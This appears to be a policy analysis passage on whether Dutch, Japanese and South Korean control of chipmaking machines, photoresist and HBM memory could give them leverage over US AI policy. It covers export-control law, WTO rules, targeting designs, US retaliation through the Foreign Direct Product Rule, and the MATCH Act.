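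Other designs avoid HBM. Cerebras, an American company, builds a processor the size of a wafer with 44 gigabytes of SRAM, very fast memory that is part of the processor. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so Cerebras needs several wafers to hold a model that would fit on one Rubin. Nvidia has also announced a processor that uses GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards, for the stage when a model reads a prompt and needs less memory speed. Samsung and SK hynix are also leading makers of GDDR7, so a broader Korean ban could stop this processor too. Companies could use these designs for some of the work of running models, but they could not switch most of their training to them within a year.

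CXMT, a fast-growing Chinese memory maker, had 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter. The Herald Business article *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* reports that Apple has been lobbying the US government for permission to use CXMT's chips. But those are ordinary memory chips, and CXMT is still raising money to expand into HBM. Huawei's shortage of foreign memory suggests that Chinese makers cannot yet supply even their own market. If they eventually could, the United States would have to replace an ally's memory with memory from a rival that could also cut off supply.

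### What a cut-off would cost South Korea

Samsung and SK hynix would at first lose less from an HBM ban than HBM's importance to AI suggests. HBM brought in about 13% of their DRAM revenue in the third quarter, based on figures from Bernstein and TrendForce. Ordinary memory had become so profitable that they were already favouring it. Wang (2026) describes in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* how both companies assigned flexible capacity to DDR5 while keeping the HBM volumes they had promised customers. SK hynix also switched some lines to ordinary memory when its HBM4 was late.

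But AI servers also use large amounts of ordinary memory. In Nvidia's newest systems, each central processor can have 1.5 terabytes of it. Without HBM, companies would build far fewer of these servers, just as the Korean makers were adding ordinary DRAM to the market. Handy warns that if AI companies cut their spending, the makers' gross margins could fall from over 80% to almost nothing within about two quarters. An HBM cut-off could make demand collapse in the same way. Memory makes up around 30% of South Korea's exports, so the damage would spread well beyond the two companies.

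South Korea would also lose accelerators it wants for itself. In October 2025 Huang promised President Lee Jae Myung that Nvidia would supply 260,000 of its latest processors to South Korea by 2030. Seoul could exempt the memory for those processors from the halt, but it would need Nvidia and TSMC to honour the arrangement during a dispute with Nvidia's own government.

### Bargaining from inside the alliance

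*Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that South Korea has aligned with the United States to gain bargaining power. It supplies the American AI industry with memory and manufacturing that are hard to replace, and uses that position to seek security commitments and access to advanced technology. Korean companies already supply Nvidia with memory, and are extending the strategy through agreements to supply Google and OpenAI and plans for robots and self-driving cars.

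Draudt-Véjares and Lee cite an October 2025 agreement in which the United States and South Korea promised to cooperate on AI hardware, models, software and standards. It's hard to tell how much of this South Korea owes to its memory chips, because Nvidia has commercial reasons to sell processors to a rich country and the United States was signing technology agreements with other allies. Draudt-Véjares and Lee write of "potential future bargaining power", and they say that being essential to a stronger partner does not mean directing it. They also warn that if the United States withdrew from the region or treated the alliance as a series of deals, South Korea could be locked into American systems without a reliable partner.

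Public statements in Seoul fit this account. In January, President Lee dismissed the threat of a 100% chip tariff as a negotiating tactic. He argued that American consumers would end up paying because South Korea and Taiwan together held 80–90% of the market, according to Liberty Times' *「最惠國待遇」失靈？*. That argument is far from a threat to withhold chips. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan said in September that the tariff talks were based on the understanding that South Korea would get terms no worse than its competitors', as The Korea Times' *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged* (2026) reports.

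Some Korean commentators want a harder line, though nobody cited here proposed stopping shipments. A Korean press comment relayed by Liberty Times calls memory the country's real bargaining chip if the government dares to use it, but it demands tariff exemptions that South Korea could enforce. In The Korea Times' *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026), a trade lawyer similarly urges the chipmakers to get written commitments while they still have leverage. The academics 장 and colleagues interviewed were more cautious. One advised Seoul not to let Washington rush it, and another wanted it to hold the United States to the promise of equal treatment with Taiwan.

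The quieter approach may already give Korean memory some protection. *美 "삼성·SK하이닉스 D램 지배력, 정부 지원 결과"…호남 반도체 증설 정조준* (이, 2026) reports that in November the United States proposed new tariffs on Korean goods and accused the Korean chip industry of building too much capacity, but left memory chips out of the additional tariffs. American AI companies could not get enough memory, which gave officials an obvious reason to spare it. If that was their reason, South Korea gained from American dependence without making a threat, and a threat would put that gain at risk, along with the American military presence that helps defend the country.

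An opinion article in The Korea Times suggests that South Korea could help slow the AI race by working with other middle powers to bring the United States and China together. It argues that they can do this because neither country would see them as seeking dominance. South Korea could hardly play that role while withholding memory from either country.

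## Legal powers, real customers and the choice of demand

The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments can already block shipments of chip goods, and in 2019 Japan tightened its licensing with three days' notice. Legislators wrote the laws behind these powers mainly to keep weapons technology from hostile states. Using these laws against the United States would be awkward, because a government would usually need a security reason and because most of the goods go to factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

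### What each country's law allows

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation lists goods with both civilian and military uses, including EUV machines, but each member state decides whether companies on its territory may export them. Under Article 9, a member state can also control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. The Dutch government used this power in 2023 to control some of ASML's immersion machines. *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures*, a legal study that uses the Dutch decision as its main example, describes it as a national power that affects the EU's exclusive power over trade, and says member states must inform the European Commission and coordinate when they use it.

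The Dutch government can act fast if it wants to. The 2023 rule took effect almost six months after it was announced, but the September 2024 extension to older immersion machines took effect the next day.

Shipments to the United States are harder to stop than shipments to Taiwan. A general authorisation in the regulation lets companies send most listed goods to a few close partners, including the United States, without applying for a licence. A member state can bar a company from using this authorisation only if it doubts that the company will follow the rules. Taiwan and South Korea are not among those partners, so ASML needs Dutch licences to send EUV machines there, and the government can refuse them. Servicing is also hard to stop. The regulation covers specially designed parts, but it covers technical help mainly when that help would serve weapons programmes or the armed forces of a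 country under an arms embargo. The Dutch government might need new rules before it could order ASML's engineers to stop work.

The Netherlands would also have to justify the purpose of a cut-off. *The power of control*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations in 2023, contrasts the EU's rules with the American export-control law of 2018, which openly includes technological leadership and foreign policy among its aims. The EU's rules are much narrower. However, in its 1995 Werner judgment, the European Court of Justice accepted that a serious disturbance to foreign relations can affect a state's security. A Dutch minister could use that reasoning to defend a cut-off over dangerous AI. A cut-off meant to win lower tariffs or better access to AI models would be much harder to defend, and ASML could challenge it in court. As Casteels notes, the Dutch have only ever restrained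 ASML under American pressure, so nobody knows how the law would work if used against an American interest.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to export goods on a security list, which includes EUV resist, to any destination. Within days, the trade ministry could treat sales to Taiwan or the United States as it treated sales to South Korea in 2019. Most older resist is not on the list, and adding it could take months. When Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in 2023, the change took effect almost four months after it was announced. Article 10 of the Act is a faster route. It lets the cabinet order trade restrictions when Japan's peace and security particularly require them, but the cabinet must then ask the Diet, Japan's parliament, for approval within twenty days. Japan has used this power against North Korea, but a cabinet would struggle to get the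 Diet to approve its use against the United States, whose troops help defend Japan.

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act is the best suited to a dispute with an ally. It has a licensing system for strategic goods, and its Article 5 also lets the trade minister restrict or ban exports to a country that places unfair or discriminatory burdens on Korean trade. A 100% American tariff on Korean chips might meet that description, but a refusal to share AI models probably would not. In 2019 South Korea took about five weeks, including a public comment period, to drop Japan from its list of preferred partners.

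### What the WTO rules allow

The GATT, the World Trade Organization's main treaty, bans most export restrictions other than duties, and refusing licences counts as a restriction. It also requires members to treat one another equally, so an order against American buyers alone would break both rules.

The security exception in Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a case between Ukraine and Russia that panels may check whether such an emergency exists, and that ordinary political or economic quarrels do not qualify. On that reading, a cut-off over access to AI models would probably be unlawful. A government could argue that the race to build dangerous AI is itself an emergency, but no panel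 has ruled on anything similar.

In practice the WTO would hardly restrain the suppliers. The United States has blocked appointments to its appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing. American officials have long maintained that each state may judge its own security needs, and they rejected the 2022 panel rulings against American steel tariffs. They would find it awkward to argue the opposite against the Dutch. The free-trade agreement between South Korea and the United States goes further, requiring a tribunal to accept the security exception whenever either side invokes it.

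### The aiming problem

In 2019 Japan could target South Korea by controlling exports to it, because the factories it wanted to affect were there. The American AI industry is harder to target this way, because Nvidia, Google and OpenAI don't buy lithography machines or photoresist, and the HBM for their accelerators goes first to a packaging plant, usually in Taiwan.

| Goods | Where they go | Yearly sales to all buyers | Yearly sales to American soil |
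|---|---|---|---|
| ASML machines and service | Taiwan 32%, South Korea 31%, China 23%, United States 13% (machines only, third quarter of 2026) | €32.7 billion (2025) | €4.1 billion (2025) |
| Japanese photoresist | Chip factories, mostly in East Asia | About $2.2 billion (2025) | About $0.2 billion |
| Korean HBM | Packaging plants, mostly in Taiwan | About $65 billion (at the rate of the third quarter of 2026) | Very little |

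The regional shares for ASML come from Tom's Hardware and the annual totals from ASML's tax report. The resist figures are rough estimates based on 70–75% of the $3.08 billion that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo gives for the world market, including sales inside Japan. They also depend on the assumption that American factories' share of resist use matches their share of world chip production. Thierry Breton, then an EU commissioner, put that production share at about 10% in 2021. The HBM total is four times Bernstein's third-quarter estimate for Samsung and SK hynix.

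Company accounts can obscure where products are shipped. Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Earned 66 Trillion Won in U.S. Last Year* (2026) reports that American customers provided 69% of SK hynix's sales in 2025, including an estimated 23.9% from Nvidia. These figures cover all its memory, not just HBM, and are based on who buys it rather than where it is shipped. ASML's 13% counts machines shipped to the United States. A ban on exports to the United States would therefore stop some of ASML's machines but almost none of the HBM that Nvidia buys.

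The three countries would also risk very different amounts of revenue. Japan would risk only about $2.2 billion of resist sales, little enough that the government could compensate the companies. South Korea would risk around thirty times as much, and its companies' profits are very high. The Dutch total is growing quickly, with ASML expecting sales of €44–45 billion in 2026.

China is much easier to target because its AI chip designers depend on factories inside China. International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales, roughly €9 billion, to come from China. *SK hynix* (2026), a summary of the company's US filings by the data service SEC-API, reports that China accounted for 24.8% of the company's second-quarter revenue.

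### Stopping shipments to American soil

The simplest design is a ban on exports to the United States. It would affect about €1.1 billion of ASML's machine sales a quarter, based on the third quarter of 2026. It would hurt Intel, Micron's new factory in Idaho, and the American plants of TSMC and Samsung. American AI companies would feel little effect at first, because TSMC would keep making their processors in Taiwan.

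A chipmaker with factories in Taiwan and America would hardly need to evade a ban on shipping machines to American soil, because it could install its next machines in Taiwan and send the finished chips to America. Secretly moving a machine to Arizona would be harder because, according to Casteels, ASML says it can account for every EUV machine through remote telemetry. A Japanese ban on shipping resist to America would miss some of the supply, because Tokyo Ohka Kogyo makes some resist in Oregon. A Korean ban on HBM to American soil would achieve almost nothing before SK hynix's Indiana plant opens in 2028.

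ASML might lose very little, because it could sell the withheld machines to customers in Asia. But those sales would make the ban's effects harder to reverse. Although the government could lift the ban in a day, an American chipmaker that had lost its place in the queue might wait years for another machine. Some customers are already asking about deliveries in 2029 and 2030.

A ban of this kind would most harm the American effort to bring chipmaking home. An administration that cares about new factories in Arizona and Idaho might make a small concession to protect them, but it would be unlikely to change its AI policy.

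### Stopping anyone who supplies American AI companies

Supplier governments could instead make their licences conditional, so that TSMC would receive Dutch machines and Japanese resist only if it promised not to use them for accelerators ordered by listed American companies. This would affect the intended companies but do much more harm to everyone else. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States together accounted for 76% of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter, about €6.4 billion, and all of that business would be at risk if chipmakers refused the condition.

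TSMC would have to choose between some of its best customers and the machines it needs to make all its leading chips. Taiwan would also have to choose, and it relies on the United States for its defence. Neither TSMC nor Taiwan has wronged the Netherlands or Japan.

The condition would be hard to enforce for machines and resist. An EUV machine may print processors for Apple and Nvidia on the same day, and a bottle of resist carries no record of which chips it was used to make. Dutch or Japanese inspectors would need access to TSMC's production records, which its customers would want to keep secret. The suppliers also have no equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, so they could punish a breach only by refusing the next licence.

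South Korea could target its restrictions more precisely. HBM makers test each product with a particular processor. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share sale, also describes custom HBM that builds some of a processor's functions into the base die. Memory made for one Nvidia processor is of limited use to anyone else, and the seller knows who it is for. A Korean official could therefore refuse licences for HBM meant for American AI processors and still approve licences for HBM meant for a Korean or European design.

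Buyers could evade even this. A company outside the United States could order the accelerators and rent them over the internet to an American AI company, which would not need to import any chips. To stop that, South Korea would have to track the accelerators after sale. The United States has tried to do this with much stronger legal tools, and smugglers still got many chips into China.

Lifting the conditions would be easy, but recovery would be slow, because TSMC would by then have given the capacity to other customers.

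### Slowing licences and servicing by degrees

Officials can also slow down licensing by asking for more documents, replacing bulk licences with individual ones, or taking the full time allowed for each decision. This comes closest to what Japan did in 2019. Officials can choose which buyers to delay, and they can increase or end the delay without a new law or a public retreat.

It also gives the buyer time to prepare, as South Korean companies did in 2019. American chipmakers could do the same with resist, but not with EUV machines, because the order book is already full. Late spare parts would matter much sooner than late machines, so this design suits servicing better than sales, if Dutch officials could find a legal basis for it.

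Quiet pressure is easier for the other side to accept. According to ECFR, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to restrict China's access to chip technology without a joint statement or a press conference. The Dutch prime minister would only say "we're not saying anything about it". China threatened to retaliate, but its response to the Dutch controls had been mostly cautious when ECFR wrote. A quiet slowdown in supplies might likewise let Washington make a concession without appearing to have given in.

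The United States might mistake a deliberate slowdown for a staff shortage, or recognise it as a threat but not know what would end it. South Korea faced that uncertainty in 2019. The supplier would need to state its demand privately and precisely, then show that the delays grew or shrank depending on the American response.

Gradual delay looks like the most usable of the three designs for the Netherlands and Japan, because it costs them least and they can stop at any point. South Korea's best option is probably a condition on who receives its HBM, since it can tell which memory is for which customer. None of the three countries would gain much from a ban on shipments to US territory.

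### Companies that would rather sell

Every design relies on companies that want to keep selling. A government can forbid ASML to export a machine, but it cannot make the company eager to help officials find the loopholes, which ASML's staff know better than any official does.

ASML has shown that it can put pressure on its own government. In early 2024 it hinted that it might expand abroad, after Dutch politicians proposed to limit the number of foreign students and cut tax breaks for skilled migrants. In March the government responded with Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion plan for housing, transport, training and the electricity grid around Eindhoven, near ASML's headquarters. ASML then agreed to plan a large expansion near Eindhoven. According to its tax report, ASML paid €1.15 billion in income tax in the Netherlands in 2025, so the plan cost about as much as two years of that tax.

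Project Beethoven strengthens Dutch leverage by helping to keep ASML's factories and engineers in the Netherlands, since the Dutch government can license only what leaves its territory. *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* (Schenk, 2026) argues that European governments should judge subsidies by whether they extend a chokepoint, build a new one or reduce a foreign one. The money was well spent by that test. But the government got no promise from ASML to help with a cut-off, and after spending so much to keep the company, it would hesitate to give ASML a reason to leave. Schenk also points out that the Dutch government alone would have to make the decision and face any retaliation.

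ASML would also lose from a slower AI industry as an investor. It spent €1.3 billion in 2025 on a stake of about 11% in the French AI company Mistral, according to its annual report. American officials could use that stake to argue that a Dutch demand in the name of AI safety was really meant to help a European competitor.

SK hynix is at least as tied to its American customers. SK hynix (2026) announced in October that long-term agreements cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. NVIDIA (2026) describes a plan worth over $500 billion in which it will develop memory with SK hynix, while SK Telecom, another company in the same group, builds a data centre with up to two gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Halting HBM supplies would break the agreements, and the group could lose access to Nvidia's processors.

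The company's net cash of 98.7 trillion won at the end of September would cover more than a year of operating costs at the third quarter's rate, even if a cut-off ended all its sales. But it plans to give shareholders about 100 trillion won this year, which could use up that reserve. In its prospectus, the company already warns investors that dividing scarce memory among customers could bring political scrutiny.

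The Japanese resist makers might be easier to direct, because a state-backed fund owns JSR and compensating the makers for lost sales would cost little. Even they would worry about customers qualifying a rival's product. All the companies would cooperate more readily with a short cut-off that had a clear end, and whether it has one depends largely on what the governments demand.

### Which demands could work

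The earlier calculation compared *D*, the leader's loss from conceding, with *p* × *L*, the chance of a cut-off times the loss from one. A smaller demand lowers *D*. It also helps if the supplier can check compliance, because the leader can then be more confident that conceding will end the threat.

Suppose the leader concedes and keeps its word, but the supplier cannot see this clearly. Let *e* be the chance that the supplier wrongly concludes that the leader is cheating, and then responds as if it had refused. The leader now yields only if

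*p* × (1 − *e*) × *L* > *D*

If *L* is 100 and *p* is 0.5, the leader will give up at most 30 when *e* is 0.4, and at most 47.5 if good inspection reduces *e* to 0.05. The same threat can therefore secure a larger concession when both sides can see whether the leader has made it.

Guaranteed access to models is the easiest demand to check, because users know at once whether a model works. It is also a small concession, since American companies earn money from foreign customers. An unconditional guarantee would be a larger one, because the US government would want to keep the power to suspend a model it thought dangerous. The suppliers could ask for less, such as a month's notice before any suspension and exemptions for hospitals and cybersecurity agencies. The US government already made some exemptions during the June suspension. A promise about future access could still be broken, but the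 suppliers could keep their licences short and renew them only while access continued.

Safety conditions are more burdensome and need more checking. A supplier might demand that outside experts test each new model before release and share the results with the supplier's government. Inspectors could confirm that a test took place, but it would be harder to confirm that the company had shown them its most capable system. But this demand fits the security purpose of the Dutch and Japanese laws, and the supplier could address it to companies as well as to Washington. South Korea, for example, could license HBM for any AI company that accepted the tests. Unless its government forbade it, an American company could then comply without the government conceding anything.

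Assurances against coercion work differently, because the supplier wants the United States to refrain from something. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from acting, from compellence, which aims to make it act. Deterrence is usually easier, because an opponent that does nothing need not admit that a threat influenced it. A Dutch government could say that it would slow deliveries of spare parts only if Washington cut off AI models or imposed new penalties on Dutch companies. Deliveries would continue in the meantime, and no American politician would have to announce a concession. Schenk similarly argues for using chokepoints to retaliate. South Korea's Article 5 would suit this use in a tariff dispute, and the EU has an Anti-Coercion Instrument for responding to economic pressure.

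A breach of such an assurance would usually be public, as tariffs and export orders are. Deciding whether a measure was coercive would be harder. The June order hurt Europeans, but it may have been an honest response to a security problem. A supplier that treated every such order as coercion would be demanding much more than it appeared to.

The threat of a chip cut-off is poorly suited to demanding a halt to AI development. At worst, a cut-off would stop the supply of new AI chips. A halt would give up most of what those chips are for, and would also stop companies from developing new models on the chips they already have. Counting only AI, the United States would therefore lose more by agreeing than by refusing, even if it were certain that the cut-off would come. The threat would have to harm the United States outside AI, such as through a full Japanese resist ban that stopped most production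 of phones and computers, but that would hurt Japan's other friends as much as the United States.

A dominant leader has another reason to refuse a demand that would end its lead. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out that states may fight over something small if losing it would weaken them in the next dispute. His example was Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some minor islands because it feared that losing them would make later Soviet demands harder to resist. An American government that gave up its lead in AI would have less to bargain with afterwards, and the suppliers could not credibly promise to ask for nothing more. The government would also worry that China would continue developing AI.

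If a supplier sincerely wanted AI to slow down, a cut-off would itself achieve part of its aim, so American officials would suspect that it might withhold chips whatever they agreed to. The supplier might do so anyway, to slow AI without anyone's consent, but it would then suffer the damage from a long cut-off that no concession could end.

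## How the United States can answer a threat from its suppliers

A supplier government that threatens to cut off the United States has to expect retaliation. The Netherlands has the most experience of American pressure, because US officials spent years pushing it to stop ASML from selling advanced machines to China. Those talks concerned Chinese purchases, so they are an imperfect guide to a dispute over American ones. But ASML is the strongest asset any of the three suppliers has, and if it gave the Dutch government power over Washington, the talks should show some sign of it.

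### The talks over ASML's sales to China

When the Dutch stopped ASML's first EUV sale to China in 2019, the United States had no legal means to block it. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, American parts made up too small a share of the machine for US export law to apply. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo therefore raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence then lapsed. Amuse on X is a partisan newsletter, but its account fits that of Casteels, who writes that the Dutch government withdrew the licence after Rutte visited the White House.

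In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment, then asked its allies to do the same. The following month the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, insisted that the United States could not simply impose such changes, because "the Americans need us too." According to Dylan, President Biden raised the older immersion machines with Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached the unpublished deal with the Dutch.

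In June 2023 the Dutch government issued a rule requiring ASML to get a Dutch licence to export any immersion machine with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is the error when a machine lines up a new pattern with the one beneath it. The rule covered ASML's three best immersion models.

American export controls normally don't apply to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually up to 25% for goods going to China. To extend its control, the Commerce Department cut that threshold to zero in October 2023 for immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres bound for factories that made advanced chips. A single controlled American part then gave US officials authority over the export of such a machine, even if it was built in the Netherlands.

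In September 2024 the Dutch government took back the licensing of these machines by adopting the American limits, and the United States stopped applying its own rule to them. ASML told its shareholders that it would now apply for those licences to The Hague instead of Washington.

The United States issued a last round of rules in December 2024. They used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to cover ASML machines re-exported from a third country. The United States exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, whose controls it considered close enough to its own.

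### What former officials said about Dutch leverage

Dylan asked former senior officials from both governments what had driven these decisions and coded their answers. The essay previews a forthcoming paper and draws on a few weeks of research. It does not give the number of interviewees, so "not a single" American could mean none of three or none of twenty.

The interviews support the view that without American pressure, the Dutch would not have restricted immersion machines when they did. The US officials said they could have used the Foreign Direct Product Rule from the start, and one called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration had promised to repair its alliances, and partly because they feared allied companies would remove American parts from their products. None named Dutch retaliation as a reason. Several wished they had pushed harder and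 sooner.

There is some evidence on the other side. The October 2022 controls hurt American toolmakers, Lam Research most of all, while their foreign competitors could keep selling. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge, said at the time that allies kept asking the United States to have "skin in the game", and he described the controls as a down payment. The controls also addressed an old Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV.

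The Dutch also gained time. In September 2023 their government licensed ASML to keep shipping its better immersion machines to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly shipped 21 machines there in October and 16 in November. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

Dylan doubts that either episode shows leverage. American officials would not have restricted their own companies unless they expected to slow Chinese chip production, and both governments had agreed the timetable in advance. When the Americans noticed how much ASML was shipping, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confronted its chief executive, Peter Wennink, and the Dutch revoked licences for the two newest models in January 2024. The volume of sales had also surprised Dutch officials.

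This is mostly persuasive, although the argument about the October controls proves less than Dylan wants. The United States could have restricted its own companies both because it expected results and because the Dutch had asked it to. The Dutch did give way on the rules, but sales to China by ASML, their biggest company, remained very high after the deal. China bought 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, and Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

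The officials' silence about retaliation is harder to interpret. The Dutch didn't threaten to withhold machines from American chipmakers, so US officials had nothing specific to fear. They may also have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that a small ally had worried them. And the Netherlands had much less at stake than it would in a dispute over, for example, access to all advanced AI. The interviews suggest that American officials put *p*, the chance of a cut-off in the earlier calculation, close to zero in a dispute over older machines, though they might put it higher in a more serious dispute.

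The Americans held back out of regard for their allies. A Dutch government that threatened to cut off supplies would give up that protection for leverage that nobody has yet seen work. One interviewee said that using ASML as a weapon would require a willingness to take risks that the Dutch had not shown. Dylan expects mutual destruction at best, since the Netherlands could hurt the United States badly only by wrecking ASML's business.

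### How the Foreign Direct Product Rule works

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) is really a group of rules that share a method. The method has four steps:

1. The Commerce Department specifies a type of product. It can include foreign goods made directly with American technology or software, and goods from a factory whose main equipment comes from such technology.
2. The department specifies where the product may not go without permission. This can be a country, a named company or a kind of use, such as making advanced chips.
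3. A seller whose product and customer both match must apply for an American licence, even if the product has never been in the United States.
4. The department grants or refuses the licence. A company that ships without one risks fines, criminal charges and the loss of its right to buy American goods.

Suppose ASML wants to send an immersion machine from its factory in Veldhoven to a Chinese chipmaker that Commerce has listed. The chipmaker meets the US rule's customer condition, and the machine meets its product condition if engineers used American software to make it. ASML then needs a US licence as well as a Dutch one, so either government can stop the sale.

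ASML obeys such rules because it could otherwise lose its light-source factory, its other sites and its customers in America. A company with no American suppliers or sales would have less reason to comply, so US officials worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts.

Replacing the American parts might not be enough. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill on chipmaking machines, shows how far Congress could extend American jurisdiction. It would cover machines with any American content, as well as foreign machines that contain chips presumed to have been designed or produced with American technology. Almost any modern machine contains such chips. Under the bill, ASML could still need an American licence even if it moved its light-source production to Germany.

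The United States can use the foreign direct product rule to block ASML's shipments but cannot use it to compel them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order companies to supply goods, but only if they are within American jurisdiction. He could use it to claim light sources from ASML's San Diego unit, though not to make engineers in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, finish a scanner.

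So the United States could use the FDPR to punish a Dutch cut-off. The obvious target would be ASML's Chinese business, worth about €9 billion in 2026. A Dutch ban on machines bound for the United States would put only about half as much at risk, and ASML could sell many of those machines elsewhere. It would have more trouble replacing its Chinese customers for immersion machines. The American response would therefore cost ASML more than the Dutch ban.

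The United States could also block ASML's sales to Taiwan and South Korea, but that would deprive TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix of the machines they use to make chips for American companies. It would have little reason to do that unless the Dutch had already stopped those sales. The useful threat is to block ASML's sales to China, and Congress may be about to do that for other reasons.

### The MATCH Act

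The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make chipmaking equipment a deadline to copy American controls on China. Members of the House introduced it on 2 April 2026, and the Senate version followed on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval on 22 April.

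The bill goes well beyond the existing Dutch rules. It covers every DUV immersion machine, whatever its overlay, and several machines used to etch chips or deposit material on them. It would bar sales of this equipment to all of China except existing foreign-owned factories. For listed Chinese chipmakers, it would also cover other American-linked equipment and its servicing. The office of the bill's lead Senate sponsor names CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC as companies whose factories would face these stricter terms (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

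The U.S. House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) originally gave allies a 150-day deadline, as the Senate bill does. A later House text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), extended the deadline and softened some terms.

| Provision | Senate bill as introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Officials list the machines and factories | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
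| Officials inform Congress about the talks | Within 90 days | Within 120 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences to supply listed factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| American controls on an ally's goods follow if | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and delay would harm security | Officials cannot certify that every ally has complied |

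If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the Senate deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and the House deadline on 17 August. Extensions would move them to 17 August and 16 October respectively. The administration's room to hold off, shown in the last row of the table, matters as much as the dates. Under the Senate text, it could hold off by declining to certify that diplomacy had failed, though it would then be ignoring a duty to report whether it had. The House text leaves the administration less room to hold off.

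For months the bill seemed unlikely to pass. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) attributes its revival to a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China through Singapore. The scandal weakened Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had been the most effective opponent of tighter controls in Washington.

The sponsors then tried to add the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so measures attached to it usually become law. On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees called for including the MATCH Act (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

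On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to include it. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, negotiators had replaced earlier versions' effective ban on ASML servicing restricted machines with a requirement for American permission. Congress had not yet published or passed the final defence bill, and it was unclear which deadline the text would contain. Hindustan Times reports that the allies would have eight months, which suggests the House version.

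President Trump could veto the whole package, but he wants the military spending in it, Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). On the day of Scott's decision, an advocate of tighter controls put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65%. The odds have probably risen since.

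#### The Dutch campaign against it

The Dutch government has fought the bill mainly by lobbying. Ministers raised it in Washington, and Reiners reports that even the royal family took part. In September Prime Minister Rob Jetten was confident of a compromise, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). By late November the government was preparing for an American refusal, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten to raise MATCH Act and US chip restrictions* (2026).

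The Dutch government had also hardened its language. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Dutch officials called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing that the aim was to stop the bill from passing. Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would "not be told what to do" and that Europe was considering countermeasures. According to Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*, Jetten planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

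The EU has supported the Dutch. On 30 November its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls rather than have them imposed. Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* reports that Sjoerdsma and his colleagues discussed a common European response and agreed that it would be important, but saw no need yet to say what it would contain.

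Jetten pointed out that ASML's machines are among the few technologies for which the Americans and the Chinese depend on Europe. He also appealed to American self-interest, arguing that shutting ASML out of China would encourage Chinese competitors. None of these statements threatened to withhold machines from American chipmakers, even though the bill would cost ASML a good part of its business. A government unwilling to make that threat to protect billions of euros of ASML's sales would probably need a much stronger reason to make it over AI policy.

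The bill's critics have a reasonable case. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese companies' share of toolmaking sales in China has risen from under 10% in 2021 to more than 25%. It also warns that a Chinese company might hire ASML's local staff if they could no longer service the machines. Chinese memory makers have stocked up on enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A ban on servicing would therefore be a stronger restriction than a ban on sales. IO+ expects production in Chinese factories to suffer within 12 to 18 months without servicing. That is slower than the few months estimated earlier for EUV machines, as expected for simpler machines.

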